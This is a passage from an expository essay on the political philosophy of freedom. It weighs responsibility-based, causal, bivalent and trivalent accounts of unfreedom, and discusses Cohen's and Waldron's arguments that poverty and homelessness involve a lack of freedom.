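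This is unfair to Kramer, who never said that unfreedom is the only thing worth preventing. But the story is a good objection to anyone who gives liberty absolute priority and counts only actions as restrictions on it.

Kramer's worry about Mars applies only if every omission counts as a restriction of freedom. Miller counts an omission only when someone had an obligation and failed to meet it. The caretaker was obliged to check the rooms, but no one is obliged to send the rest of us to Mars. Miller's view therefore requires us to know what people owe each other before we can say who is unfree.

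### Moral judgement inside the definition

Many critics think Miller's test gets the order wrong, because it makes us settle who had an obligation before we can say who is unfree. Suppose an egalitarian and a libertarian are arguing about whether the state should make people clear snow from their neighbours' doors. The egalitarian says it should, because the woman behind the snowdrift is unfree. On Miller's test, she is unfree only if her neighbour had an obligation to clear the snow. The libertarian thinks the neighbour had none, and so denies that she is unfree. The egalitarian can't prove otherwise without first winning the argument about obligations, so calling her unfree adds nothing to the case for the law.

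Schmidt calls this the Moral Disagreement Challenge. Miller accepts that people with different theories of justice will disagree about who is unfree. Kristjánsson's minimal standard of plausibility was supposed to reduce the disagreement, but Schmidt argues that it can't. Living in a golden castle would give somebody pleasure, which is a moral reason, however weak, for others to build him one. If any moral reason counts, he is unfree to live in a golden castle. If only sufficiently plausible reasons count, libertarians and egalitarians will disagree about which those are.

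Kramer and Oppenheim want to establish the facts first and argue about justification afterwards. On their approach, we can agree that the gaoler has made the prisoner unfree and then discuss whether the prisoner deserved it. Huseynli, who defends a causal test, says that a definition free of moral terms allows people with rival ideologies to discuss freedom meaningfully.

This is an advantage, but the definition achieves it by treating apple seeds and locked doors alike. We still face the moral questions when we ask which of these unfreedoms deserve attention. Miller would add that the word "unfree" raised those questions from the start, since we seldom tell anyone "you are making her unfree" merely to describe what is happening. Whether the causal test is better therefore depends on what we want the word for. The test suits someone who needs a starting point that all parties can accept,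 but it is much less suitable for deciding when a person has a complaint.

### Do the tests converge?

Huseynli thinks the two sides can be reconciled, because their tests agree once we understand responsibility properly. In his dissertation he suggests that to be responsible for an action is to be *answerable* for it, and that we are answerable for all our actions because they reflect our judgements about what matters. He develops the proposal in *Resolving a Debate Over Social Freedom* (2026). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, we can in principle ask people to answer for any obstacle their actions cause, without committing ourselves to blaming or praising them. If so, people are responsible for every action that makes others unfree on the causal test.

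This would change the verdict on the cupboard case. We can ask the caretaker why he closed the door, and he will have a good answer. Miller says that the woman in the cupboard is not unfree. On Huseynli's view, she is unfree, and the caretaker's answer shows only that he did nothing wrong. Huseynli seems to have the stronger argument. Miller himself insists that responsibility is different from blame, yet he excuses the caretaker because he took reasonable care, which looks like a reason for not *blaming* him.

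The apple seed case is harder. We can ask the man why he threw the seed away, but it's strange to ask him to answer for a rockfall many years later, and throwing it reflected no judgement about anyone in a cave.

Omissions remain a problem too. Huseynli's own causal test counts only actions, but the passer-by who ignores the woman's call shows what he thinks matters at least as clearly as the man in the corridor who closes a door without looking. If people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgements, the neighbour who watches the snow pile up is answerable as well. The two tests therefore give the same results for actions but different results for omissions.

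### Better distributions

Schmidt tries to keep omissions, the trapped boy included, without letting in the golden castle. He starts by equating freedom with ability, which gives us a way to describe how much freedom each person has before we say anything about unfreedom. He then says that an obstacle makes a person unfree, and not just unable, only if:

- somebody imposed the obstacle or failed to remove it,
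- as a result, freedom is worse distributed than it would otherwise have been,
- this person had enough evidence to foresee that result, and
- this makes what he did, or failed to do, wrong as far as it goes, even if something else outweighs it.

More total freedom makes a distribution better, and so does sharing freedom more equally, but neither consideration always outweighs the other. If we can give two people five freedoms each, or give one of them 1,000 and the other 1,005, Schmidt thinks we should choose the unequal distribution.

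By this standard the boy in the cave is unfree, because a passer-by would lose almost nothing by stepping on the button and the boy would regain nearly everything he has lost. The woman behind the snowdrift is unfree for the same reason. Nobody is unfree to live in a golden castle, since building it would take far more freedom from other people than it would give the owner. A driver who passes the cave in a vehicle that could move the rock doesn't make the boy unfree if the driver has no way of knowing that anyone is inside.

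Schmidt published the proposal in *Ethics* in 2016 as *Abilities and the Sources of Unfreedom*. Brookes classifies it as a responsibility view, and a person who fails Schmidt's test will usually be morally responsible for the result. In the 2013 thesis, however, Schmidt says it is not a responsibility view, because its explanation is based on the distribution of freedom.

Schmidt's account implies that some prisoners are not unfree in their cells. Suppose that a terrorist would abduct many people if we let him out. Locking him up produces a better distribution of freedom, so on this account he is not unfree. Schmidt accepts this, but replies that such cases are rare and that the terrorist still has very little freedom, because he can do very little. But a man whom guards have locked in a cell is about as clear an example of unfreedom as there is. Getting this case wrong counts heavily against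 the account, even though it gets the snowdrift case right.

The account still does not avoid the dispute between egalitarians and libertarians. Both might well agree that the neighbour would increase freedom and spread it more evenly by clearing the snow. But Schmidt also requires that leaving the snow there be wrong, other considerations aside. A libertarian who thinks we have no duty to help strangers will not accept that, whatever the effect on overall freedom.

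### When people can remove a natural obstacle

Severe diabetes is a natural obstacle that people learned to treat. Before doctors first gave patients insulin in 1922, nobody could do much for a woman with the disease who was too weak to leave her house. Suppose another woman has the same illness today and does not get insulin, although it would be easy to supply. Theorists who count only actions as restrictions on freedom will say both women are unable to go out but not unfree, unless somebody is actively keeping insulin from the second. Ability theorists will say both are unfree. Miller and Schmidt can say only the woman living today is unfree, provided someone has an obligation to supply her or supplying her would improve the distribution of freedom.

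Schmidt can explain how a medical discovery can make people unfree, even though the women can do exactly the same things and neither has been locked in. He distinguishes lacking a freedom from being unfree. Both women lack the freedom to go out, and the discovery has not made that any worse. The difference is that other people could now help and don't.

People also help to cause some obstacles that seem natural. As human activity changes the climate, more floods and droughts have human actions somewhere among their causes, and on Kramer's test that may be enough to make their victims unfree.

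Miller worried that if people were responsible for every obstacle they could remove, hardly any mere inabilities would be left, since a large enough joint effort could remove almost anything. He therefore holds people responsible only for obstacles they have an obligation to remove. But removing obstacles like untreated diabetes usually takes thousands of people, and it is often unclear which of them has the obligation. Miller writes that when we describe a person as unfree, we are in effect "calling upon the human race collectively to vindicate its behavior". If the whole human race may have to answer for a removable obstacle, then the claim that only other people can make us unfree excludes far fewer obstacles than it appears to. It still excludes our inability to fly, but few ability theorists complain about that inability either.

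## When no one prevents a person who is unable to act

Theorists who say that only other people can make someone unfree agree that a woman too ill to get out of bed is not unfree to leave her home, provided that nobody is to blame for her illness. But is she *free* to leave?

Hillel Steiner says this woman is free to go out, because he thinks a person is free to do anything that other people do not make impossible for her, and nobody is making this impossible. Matthew Kramer says she is neither free nor unfree to go out. In his view, people are free to do only what they are able to do and unfree to do only what others prevent them from doing, and she is neither able nor prevented. Those who equate freedom with ability say she is unfree because she is unable to go out.

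### Two values or three

Steiner's account is *two-valued* ("bivalent"), so for any action, a person is either free or unfree to do it. Kramer's is *three-valued* ("trivalent"), so a person can be free, unfree or neither, just as many people are neither rich nor poor.

The usual version of freedom as ability also leaves only two possibilities, free and unfree, because it treats every inability as an unfreedom, but it draws the line in a different place than Steiner does. Kramer agrees with the ability theorists about when a person is free, and mostly with Steiner about when she is unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on his account unfreedom is therefore a relation between people, but freedom is not.

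Here are the three verdicts on the five ways of being stuck in a house:

| What keeps the woman in | Steiner | Kramer | Freedom as ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A neighbour locked the door | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| (b) A snowdrift blocks the door | Free | Neither | Unfree |
| (c) She is too ill to get up | Free | Neither | Unfree |
| (d) She locked the door herself and destroyed the key | Free | Neither | Unfree |
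| (e) A neighbour could easily clear the snowdrift but leaves it | Free | Neither | Unfree |

The verdicts on (e) do not depend on how many values an account has. Steiner and Kramer both deny that failing to help can make a person unfree. Someone who disagrees could call the woman unfree in (e) and still use either two values or three.

It may sound strange to say that a woman who has destroyed her only key is free to leave. Huseynli, who defends an account like Steiner's, thinks people do talk this way. In Huseynli's example, an athlete says she can't run faster than Usain Bolt, and her coach replies that she is free to, since nobody is preventing her. Huseynli allows that the coach may be a little sarcastic, but the sarcasm works only because "you are free to do it" usually suggests that you could. Kramer's verdicts have some support from usage too, since Skinner found it natural to say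 that a blind man is neither free nor unfree to read. Since both sides can appeal to usage, they have argued mostly about what their accounts imply.

### Emily, Elmer and the rock

Kramer objects that on a two-valued account an invention can take away a person's freedom. Suppose Emily and Elmer both want to reach a rock at the top of a hill, but neither can climb that far. On Steiner's account they are both free to reach it, because nobody is stopping them. Then Elmer invents a tool that makes the climb possible and refuses to let Emily use it. Now he is stopping her, so she seems to have become unfree to reach the rock, although she can still do everything she could before.

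*Freedom Without Trimmings*, a 2022 chapter by Carter and Steiner, rejects three-valued accounts. According to Huseynli, they reply to this example that climbing the hill with one's own limbs and climbing it with Elmer's tool are different actions. On this view, Emily is still free to climb with her own limbs, though unable to, and Elmer has made her unfree only to climb with the tool.

On this reply, Emily still seems to lose a freedom. Before the tool existed, nobody was stopping her from using it, so on Steiner's account she was presumably free to use it even then, and she has now lost that freedom. Huseynli accepts that inventions can make people less free and thinks this is a strength of the account, because it draws attention to the person who now stands between Emily and the rock. One could say the same of a diabetic whom somebody keeps from getting insulin.

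Huseynli adds that Kramer has the same problem when he measures how free a person is overall. Kramer counts a person's freedoms and unfreedoms but leaves out her mere inabilities. Before the invention, Emily is merely unable to reach the rock, so this does not count. Afterwards it counts as an unfreedom, and her score falls. Kramer calls this result "admittedly rather counter-intuitive".

### Becoming freer by becoming disabled

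The way Kramer measures freedom causes him more trouble when people lose abilities. The simplest fraction, F/(F + U), where F stands for a person's freedoms and U for her unfreedoms, can rise when a prisoner falls ill. Kramer uses a different formula:

overall freedom = F² / (F + U)

Kramer's score is the simple fraction multiplied by F, so it reflects both how many things a person can do and how large a share they make up. Suppose an illness reduces a woman's freedoms from 100 to 50 and her unfreedoms from 900 to 450. The simple fraction stays at a tenth, but Kramer's score falls from 10 to 5, which is surely closer to the truth.

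But Huseynli describes a case that squaring the number does not solve. A prisoner is able to do 100 things, and his guards prevent him from doing another 900. His score is 100²/1,000, which is 10. He then tries to kill himself and is left disabled. He can still do the same 100 things, but he could now do only 25 of the other 900 if the guards let him. The remaining 875 have become mere inabilities and no longer count. His score is now 100²/125, which is 80, so by this measure his injury has made him eight times as free.

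Huseynli compares this with defining freedom by what people want. On that definition, an authoritarian government's subjects could become freer by coming to want only what it allows, without anything around them changing. Kramer, like nearly everyone else in the debate, rejects that idea. But nothing around the prisoner has changed either, and on Kramer's measure he has become freer by being able to do less. Carter and Steiner also say three-valued accounts have implausible implications, and they call Kramer's adjustment of the formula "remedial tweaking" that does not solve the problem.

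These objections do more damage to Kramer's formula than to his claim that the ill woman is neither free nor unfree. He could keep three values and measure overall freedom by counting F alone, as Garnett does. The prisoner would then score 100 both before and after his injury. But Kramer would be measuring freedom the same way the ability theorists do, and his separate category of unfreedom would not affect how free anyone is.

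Steiner's account gives a better answer about the prisoner. The guards would still stop him from climbing the wall if he recovered, so he is exactly as unfree as before. But by the same reasoning, an athlete completely paralysed in an accident that is nobody's fault loses no freedom. Huseynli extends this reasoning to an imagined planet, Alderaan, whose people belong to a religion that teaches them to paralyse themselves once their technology is as advanced as it can be. They all take a paralysing pill, and robots look after them for the rest of their lives. Since nobody can move, nobody can get in anyone's way, and Huseynli concludes that on this account each of them has the highest possible degree of freedom.

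He tells the story to ask what this kind of freedom could be worth to people who can't do anything. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the definition. Defining freedom as ability makes both examples easier to handle, since on that view the people of Alderaan have almost no freedom and the prisoner has neither gained nor lost any.

Kramer also objects that two-valued accounts make everyone infinitely free, since nobody is preventing me from flying to the sun, living for a million years, and so on without end. Carter and Steiner deny that infinite freedom follows. They also object that Kramer weighs freedoms by their value. A freedom might be valuable, harmful or neither, but Kramer treats each one as either valuable or not, so he uses two values where three would be most natural. They prefer a two-valued account that they call more "austere", which does not weigh freedoms by how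 good they are.

### Locking in someone who can't get up

Suppose the neighbour locks the ill woman's door while she is too weak to get out of bed. Either the illness or the lock alone would be enough to keep her inside. Has the neighbour made her unfree?

An ability theorist will say that she was already unfree to leave and that, for the moment, the lock changes nothing. Kramer must also say that it changes nothing, but for a different reason. On his account, other people make a person unfree to do something only if she could do it without their interference, and this woman could not. So she is still neither free nor unfree to leave, although someone has locked her in.

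Kramer accepts this kind of result. In one example, Albert is in a cave when his enemy Theodore pushes a boulder across the entrance. At the same moment, a gust of wind hits the boulder hard enough to have moved it there without Theodore. Kramer concludes that Albert is unable to get out but not unfree. On this view, the same push on a calm day would have made Albert unfree, so whether Theodore has taken away his freedom depends on the wind. This is hard to believe, because Theodore has shut Albert in the cave either way.

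Under Huseynli's definition, being prevented from acting makes a person unfree even if they could not have acted anyway. Albert is unfree because Theodore prevents him from leaving, and the ill woman is unfree because the lock would stop her if she recovered and tried the door. Huseynli thinks Carter and Steiner seem to hold this view too, although they do not discuss it explicitly. Of the three answers, only this one implies that the lock changes the woman's freedom.

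But if the woman can't get as far as the door, it is not obvious why she should care whether it is locked. If she has no reason to care, then the freedom she loses on Steiner's account does not matter.

### Permission without possibility

In his 1997 article *Freedom, Liberty, and Property*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff tried to explain why such a loss might matter. He proposed using "liberty" for what is permissible and "freedom" for what is a real possibility. He agreed with the political left that permission does not make anything possible, and with the right that permission is still worth having. Each side goes wrong when it claims that its own idea is all that either word can mean.

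Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, points out that people do not always speak as Wolff proposes. We say that escaped convicts are still at liberty, although nobody has permitted them to be. Wolff's liberty is also different from Steiner's freedom. If the neighbour locks the door illegally, the woman still has the law's permission to leave, but on Steiner's account she is not free to. Still, permission and the absence of interference both raise the question of what they are worth to someone who can't use them. Wolff gives three reasons why a person might care about a permission of this kind:

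- She may enjoy living in a tolerant and varied society, where the law allows many ways of life.
- People she cares about may be able to use the permission, and she may be glad for them.
- She may be able to use it herself one day.

Cohen replies that all three reasons depend on a real possibility that somebody has or will have. A society becomes varied only if some people can do the things that the law permits. If I like living in such a society, I would like it just as much if the permission did not extend to me. I would also be just as glad that my friends can do something if I were not permitted to do it myself. And if I may be able to use the permission later, Cohen says, I have a reason to value having it later. Having it now is only a sign that I will probably still have it then.

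The ill woman, for example, may enjoy watching a busy street from her window, be glad that her children can go out to play, and hope to go out again herself. None of this would be worth much if nobody ever went outside.

Cohen perhaps dismisses the third reason too quickly. The woman doesn't know when she will be well enough to get up, so she has a reason to want the door unlocked today, much as people want a fire escape even when there is no fire. But a fire escape's value also comes from what people could do with it, and the woman would lose this reason if she were certain never to recover. So Cohen seems right that none of Wolff's reasons shows that a permission has value apart from what it makes possible.

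A permission that nobody can use may still be a liberty, as Berlin thought.

### The ban on going to Australia

Cohen rejects Wolff's reasons but thinks there is a better one. If a state forbade him to travel to Australia, he would consider it an insult, even if he never wanted to go and never had the money. He would still have reason to object, even though the ban would not take away anything he could do or wanted to do.

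He also considers the reverse case, in which he is forbidden to enter Australia but could get in with an undetectable forged passport. He would then have the real possibility of entering but not the permission, and might still regret lacking the permission.

Cohen explains both reactions by saying that a ban expresses a judgement about his status. For the same reason, he thinks it is worse for the state to forbid him to visit a city than for a railway company to refuse to take him there without payment. The state is trying to make him unfree in a way that nobody needs to be, while the company's refusal implies nothing about what sort of person he is.

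Cohen believes that inability is a lack of freedom, but he concedes that how other people treat a person can matter to her even when it has no effect on what she can do. He denies that what matters in such cases is freedom. His objection to the ban concerns "who presumes to restrict my freedom, and why they seek to do so".

### Value that does not depend on ability

Some philosophers draw a different conclusion from examples like this one. They say freedom has *ability-independent value*, meaning that it can matter morally whether other people cause an inability, even though the person is just as unable either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this idea to Peter Morriss, Pietro Intropi and Huseynli. If they are right, there is a moral reason to distinguish the woman's illness from the neighbour's lock.

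Huseynli takes the argument that there must be some point in mentioning the obstacle when we talk about freedom from Morriss's 2012 article, *What Is Freedom If It Is Not Power?* The Encyclopedia suggests that the point may be respect. Treating people respectfully includes not constraining them, so a person can object to a law that forbids her to do something even if she never could have done it.

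Huseynli develops this with a distinction for which he cites Intropi. Freedom can be valuable because it is good for the people who have it, or because leaving people alone is something we owe one another. On the first view, we should try to give people more freedom, and curing an illness may do so better than unlocking a door. On the second, we should keep out of other people's way, and an illness can't wrong anybody because it has no obligations.

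A person who values freedom only for the second reason has a good argument for Steiner's definition. Once everyone has stopped interfering with the ill woman, they have done everything freedom requires of them, so it makes sense to call her free. But it is difficult to value freedom only for this reason. Someone who did would see nothing to regret, as far as freedom goes, in what the people of Alderaan have done to themselves.

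Huseynli's 2025 article *The Ability-Independent Value of Freedom* continues an inquiry from his dissertation into whether freedom can be worth anything to someone who is completely paralysed. He first considers whether it could be useful to her and finds very little use in it. Suppose two history students in Leningrad must write a dissertation on Lenin to succeed as scholars. One loses the eyesight he needs for archival work, and a supervisor rejects the other's proposal. The first student is still free to write the dissertation, but this does not help him become a scholar. Huseynli agrees that the ability to write it would have been useful to both.

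Huseynli then argues that a completely paralysed woman in a liberal democracy has the status of a free citizen like everybody else. If the government took away her vote or her freedom of expression, it would take away that status, even if she could not have used either on her own. But this example does not quite isolate the value he is looking for. As he notes, paralysed people can often express themselves with help, as Stephen Hawking did by twitching a muscle in his cheek. A woman who can vote with somebody's help can use her vote, so Cohen could say that its value comes from what it makes possible.

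Huseynli's other main argument is that leaving a person free to do something foolish or wicked may show that others trust her not to do it, and trusting someone is one way to respect her. He applies this even to the freedom to torture babies. He imagines one world in which nobody would stop you, but nobody does it because everyone is decent, and another in which robots stand guard because a few people would do it. No babies suffer in either world, but he thinks people in the first have something valuable that people in the second lack.

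This may be true of people who can do harm, like those in Huseynli's examples of trust. It is harder to see how it applies to a woman who can't move. Guarding babies from her would be pointless, and she might find it more absurd than insulting.

### Liberty or status?

The argument from Cohen's example to a separate value of liberty seems to go like this:

1. Forbidding a person to do what she could never do leaves her abilities as they were.
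2. She can still reasonably object to the ban.
3. So the ban takes away something that matters other than an ability.
4. What it takes away is liberty.

Cohen accepts the first three steps but would replace "liberty" in the fourth with "standing" or "dignity". One way to decide between liberty and standing is to change the example so that only one is at stake. Suppose that every country closes its borders to everyone for a month to stop an epidemic. Cohen loses the same permission to visit Australia as before, but he has hardly any reason to feel insulted. Suppose instead that the Australian parliament passes a resolution declaring people of his kind unworthy to set foot in the country, but leaves the law unchanged and lets them in. He still has permission to visit and no one interferes with him, but the insult is as bad as before.

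His complaint seems to depend on the insult rather than the loss of liberty, which supports Cohen. *The Symbolic Value of Freedom* (2025) offers a way to connect the two. It argues that having certain freedoms can represent something else of value, such as equality or the dignity of citizenship. A permission I will never use might then matter to me because of what it represents.

However, equal status does not seem to be the whole explanation. A government might forbid all its citizens ever to leave the country and give no reason. This order treats everyone alike and does not suggest that any group is inferior. A citizen too ill ever to travel can still complain that the government has no business giving such an order to her or anyone else. Steiner's followers will say that her complaint is about liberty because it is about an unjustified restriction. Cohen could answer that the government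 insults all its citizens equally by acting as if it owed them no justification. The two sides would then agree about what is wrong with the order and differ only over whether to call it a loss of liberty.

Examples like these show that preventing a person from acting can wrong her in a way that an illness can't, even when she could not have acted anyway, but they don't show that her inability leaves her free. Sen held that the thugs in the park add something especially objectionable to a person's inability to walk there, and an ability theorist can say the same about a travel ban on someone who will never be able to travel.

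Kramer's account has more difficulty with the ban. For him, a citizen whose illness alone would keep her from travelling is neither free nor unfree to go abroad, both before and after the government's order. The order doesn't change an ability theorist's verdict on her freedom either, but he never meant the word "unfree" to pick out what other people do. Kramer does, so it is awkward for him that the word doesn't apply here. He could drop the condition that a person is unfree only if she would otherwise be able to act, and call her unfree whenever others would stop her if she tried. He would then agree with Huseynli about whom a ban or a lock makes unfree, and could still say that someone too ill to get up, whose door nobody has locked, is neither free nor unfree to leave.

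## Whether lack of money is lack of freedom

Berlin thought that a traveller who is too poor to make a journey, like one who is too ill, lacks the ability to go but not the liberty. In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen disagreed about the poor traveller. Illness can keep a person at home without anyone else doing anything, but if all she lacks is the fare, other people will stop her when she tries to board the train.

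The essay attacks an argument that Cohen attributes to the political right:

1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but lack of means does not.
2. To lack money is to lack means, not to suffer interference.
3. So poverty is not a lack of freedom.
4. The primary task of government is to protect freedom.
5. So relief of poverty is not part of the primary task of government.

Steps 1 to 3 are about what words mean, and steps 4 and 5 are about what governments should do. Berlin accepted step 3 but not step 4, so he could support welfare spending while denying that it made anybody freer. On Cohen's reading, Rawls took much the same position.

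Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject 1, 2 or 4. Ability theorists reject 1, since they don't see how a person can be free to do what she is unable to do. Berlin rejects 4. Cohen leaves both disputes aside and rejects only 2, which he believed nobody had challenged in print. He thought this was the more powerful reply because it accepts his opponents' definition of freedom. If freedom is the absence of interference, and poor people face interference because they are poor, then his opponents must agree that poor people lack freedom.

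### At the ticket barrier

By "interference" Cohen means something that other people do, so a limp does not count. He includes interference that would happen if a person tried to act. A woman who stays at home because she knows the conductor would put her off the train is therefore as unfree to ride as one whom he does put off. Cohen also assumes that the state fully enforces the law. His argument then goes like this:

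- Owning a thing means having the right to stop other people from using it. A distribution of property is therefore a distribution of rights to interfere.
- Owners who put things up for sale or rent will give up this right in return for money.
- So a person who has the money can remove the interference, and a person who doesn't have it can't.
- Money therefore gives people freedom, in the sense of non-interference, and not just the ability to use a freedom they already had.

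Cohen's main example is an able-bodied woman who wants to visit her sister in Glasgow but can never save enough for the fare. She is physically able to board the train, but the staff will stop her at the barrier or eject her from the carriage. In a second example, a woman without money takes a sweater from the counter at Selfridge's, the London department store. Someone will stop her outside and take it back.

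Cohen agrees with the objection that a rich woman isn't free to take the sweater without paying either, but he points out that she can take it by paying, whereas the poor woman has no way to take it. To the objection that wealth brings its own unfreedoms, such as investments that need constant attention and a higher risk of kidnapping, he replies that he is only describing what money itself does, whatever else may happen to people who have it.

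Berlin's own definition seems to support Cohen's view that lack of money is lack of freedom. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*, Berlin wrote that a person lacks freedom when human practices have closed doors to her, whether or not anyone intended this. Cohen remarks that if a railway controls access to its platforms with smart cards, a woman who can't pay literally faces a closed door.

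### Money as a ticket

To illustrate the point, Cohen imagines a society without money. The state owns everything and gives each person tickets that list what she may do, such as ploughing a certain field or going to a certain opera. If she tries to do anything else, armed force stops her. She is free to do only what her tickets allow, so if none of them lists a trip to Glasgow, she is unfree to go there.

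Now suppose each ticket offers a choice between sets of actions, for instance A and B and C, or B and D, or E alone. Cohen says a sum of money works like such a ticket. Fifty pounds might allow someone to travel to Glasgow and have lunch there, or take home the sweater, or go to the cinema four times. Someone who knew every price and could calculate fast enough could write out the full list, even though it isn't printed on the banknotes.

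There is a difference, because private owners can do as they like. Selfridge's may refuse to sell a sweater to a woman who has the money, or give it to one who hasn't. Money is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for getting the sweater. Cohen borrows a term from J. L. Mackie and calls money an *inus condition*, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, the woman can take the sweater home if she has the money, knows where to go, is old enough to make a contract, and finds the shop willing to sell. Together these conditions are enough, but without the money the rest would not be. The whole set isn't necessary, because the shop might give her the sweater.

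Cohen thinks this difference is small. He changes the ticket society so that officials may admit people without tickets and turn away people with them, as often as shops and railways serve people without money and refuse people with it. Tickets would still largely determine what people were free to do. The woman's chance of a free ride from a generous train company is too small to matter.

This reply depends on how owners actually behave, so money is not linked to freedom by definition in the way that tickets were at first. That should not worry Cohen much, because a dictator may also choose not to enforce his laws, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in a similar discussion, and we still say that they restrict freedom.

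Cohen argues that Berlin's mistake was to think of money as something people have, like strength or intelligence. Berlin wrote of someone "too poor or too ignorant or too feeble" to use his legal rights, as if these were three examples of the same problem. But if I change ten one-pound coins for a ten-pound note, I have a different object and the same money. Money can be an entry in a computer. If everyone were honest and had a perfect memory, it could be nothing more than common knowledge of who was entitled to what. Strong muscles would be useful to a person living outside society, but money would not, because its whole purpose is to get other people to let us have things.

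### Where inability comes in

None of this implies that illness makes a person unfree. Cohen assumes for the sake of argument that only interference reduces freedom. On that assumption, a paralysed man is free to cross a square if nobody would stop him were he able to cross. If somebody paid the Glasgow woman's fare and she then became too ill to leave her bed, there would be no case for calling her unfree to travel. Cohen himself did not believe that only interference reduces freedom, but people who do believe it can accept what he says about money.

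It is also hard to fit services into the argument, though Cohen speaks of "goods and services" together. If nobody stopped the woman from taking the sweater, she would have it. But if a hospital let a woman who couldn't pay into the operating theatre, she still wouldn't have an operation, because she would need a surgeon's help. Theorists who think that failing to help someone can make her unfree may count this case as a lack of freedom, while those who count only actions, such as Steiner and Kramer, will not.

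An example near the start of Cohen's essay has a similar problem. When a special bus service stops running, a poor woman says she no longer feels free to visit her sister in a distant town, and Cohen says she is right. But no one is keeping her off the bus, since it no longer runs. She may be unfree to take the train, but that was also true while the bus was running. To say that she has lost a freedom, we have to count the withdrawal of a service as interference, which many of his opponents would refuse to do.

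His argument therefore works best for things that poor people could use if others let them, such as food, clothes, land, empty houses and seats on trains. These are a large part of what money buys.

### The conductor's right to stop her

Some of Cohen's opponents would say that the conductor does not restrict the woman's freedom, because she has no right to the seat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the libertarians Robert Nozick and Murray Rothbard, and more recently Ralf Bader, as defining freedom in terms of rights or moral permissions. On this kind of definition, stopping a person from doing something takes away her freedom only if she had a right to do it, or if whoever stops her has no right to stop her.

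Cohen objects that this contradicts ordinary language. When a police officer arrests a trespasser, the trespasser becomes unfree, however justified the arrest may be. His other objection is that people who define freedom by rights can't use it to justify private property:

1. If freedom depends on rights, we must know what rights people have before we can say who is free.
2. We must therefore know whether private property is legitimate before we can say whether enforcing it takes away anyone's freedom.
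3. So we can't argue that private property is legitimate because it protects freedom.

If we define freedom without mentioning rights, enforcing private property restricts freedom, because owners stop non-owners from using things. Whether or not the definition mentions rights, it can't justify private property on its own.

Libertarians can avoid the circle if they have some other argument for property, for instance that people own themselves and whatever they make. Waldron (1991), in *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom*, accepts this but thinks it has a serious drawback, because they can no longer praise a country as free for protecting property. On their definition, that would be a tautology. He also finds it ironic that liberals choose such a definition, since they used to criticise theorists of positive liberty for saying that a person loses no freedom when others stop him from doing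 wrong.

The definition also weakens the original argument at step 4. If freedom means not having one's rights violated, then "the primary task of government is to protect freedom" means only that governments should enforce rights. A socialist who thinks that poor people have a right to assistance can agree with this and still reject step 5. To get from 4 to 5, the libertarian would have to show that there is no such right, which he can't do by appealing to freedom so defined.

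### How she came to be poor

Hayek would defend step 2 differently. In his view only intentional coercion takes away freedom, and nobody intended the Glasgow woman to be short of money. Her wages and the price of the ticket result from decisions by a great many people who have never heard of her. Waldron quotes a later book in which Hayek says that the effect of market outcomes on particular people "was neither intended nor foreseen by anyone".

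This may be true of her poverty, but the conductor intends to put her off the train. So she seems to be unfree to travel to Glasgow even by Hayek's own test, whatever the causes of her low income.

Berlin distinguished these two questions and still came to the opposite conclusion. Cohen quotes a passage from *The First and the Last*, a book published after Berlin's death, in which Berlin says that a poor man is free to rent a room in an expensive hotel but lacks the means to use this freedom. If a man-made economic system has kept him from earning more, then it has deprived him of the freedom to earn money, "not of freedom to rent the room". But the hotel staff will throw the man out if he moves in without paying, however he came to be poor. We don't need to know who was responsible for a prisoner's conviction to see that he is unfree to leave his cell, and it is hard to see why the hotel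 should be different.

Hayek could reply with his defence of general rules, since the conductor treats every passenger alike. But although the railway requires everyone to pay, some people can't afford the fare. Waldron quotes the French novelist Anatole France, who wrote that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

### Nowhere to sleep

Waldron's own subject is homelessness, and his argument starts from the obvious fact that everything we do has to be done somewhere. It goes roughly as follows:

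1. Nobody is free to do something unless there is a place where he is free to do it.
2. In any private place, the owner decides who may be there.
3. A homeless person has no private place of his own, so he can be in one only as long as an owner lets him.
4. Apart from such favours, then, he is free to act only in public places, such as streets and parks.
5. If the law forbids an act in public places too, there is nowhere that he is free to do it.

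No law forbids sleeping in general, and a law against sleeping on the subway barely affects people with homes, because they can sleep at home. For someone without a home, it may close one of the last places left to sleep. Waldron reports that a court struck down a ban on sleeping in public in Clearwater, Florida, partly because it would have applied to people asleep in their cars. The Miami police then proposed an ordinance that was more specifically worded but broader than the city's old ban, since it also covered cooking and putting up temporary shelters. When a man who lived on the steps of the federal courthouse asked where they expected him to sleep, a police sergeant admitted that it was a good question.

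Some libertarians have proposed private ownership of all land, including the streets. Waldron observes that a homeless person in such a country would have no freedom except with the owners' permission, because he would have no right to be anywhere. He concludes that homeless people are free in the United States only "to the extent that our society is communist", by which he means that some of its land is common property.

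Waldron argues that the homeless lack freedom, not just ability. Most of them could easily climb a garden wall or open a door, but somebody would drag them away. He also argues that the opportunity to get a home does not make them free in the meantime, since "one cannot pee in an opportunity". A prisoner who could get parole by applying for it is still in prison until he gets it. The opportunity is also hard to use, because it is difficult to impress an employer or a landlord with nowhere to wash and no address.

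The hardest objection is about intention. Each owner means to keep the homeless man out of his own garden, but none means to leave him with nowhere to go. Waldron is willing to concede that we might therefore refuse to say, without qualification, that the man is unfree to sleep. But we would still have to say that he is unfree to sleep in each particular place in the city, and it would be odd to care about each of these restrictions and not about all of them together. In any case, the officials who ban sleeping in public know that private places are already closed to him.

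This is a stronger case than the train or the sweater. The woman can live without going to Glasgow, but nobody can choose not to sleep. And the final obstacle is often a law that officials made with homeless people in mind, so it is hard to describe as an unintended result of the market.

### "Merely formal freedom"

Socialists often describe a freedom that poor people can't use as "merely formal". Carter (2010), in *The Myth of ‘Merely Formal Freedom’*, argues that the phrase is confused. Sweet (2022), in *An Explanation of the Formal-Substantive Freedom Distinction (and Why it Matters)*, disagrees with him but sets out the three meanings that he considered:

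- *Formal freedom is legal permission, together with a law against stopping people from using it.* Then someone whom a gang illegally keeps at home is formally free to go out. But supporters of the free market don't think that such a person has all the freedom she needs.
- *Formal freedom is legal permission that other people respect in practice.* Then a country could legalise shooting one's neighbours, and people who never dared to leave their houses would still be formally free. Supporters of the free market would not be satisfied with this either.
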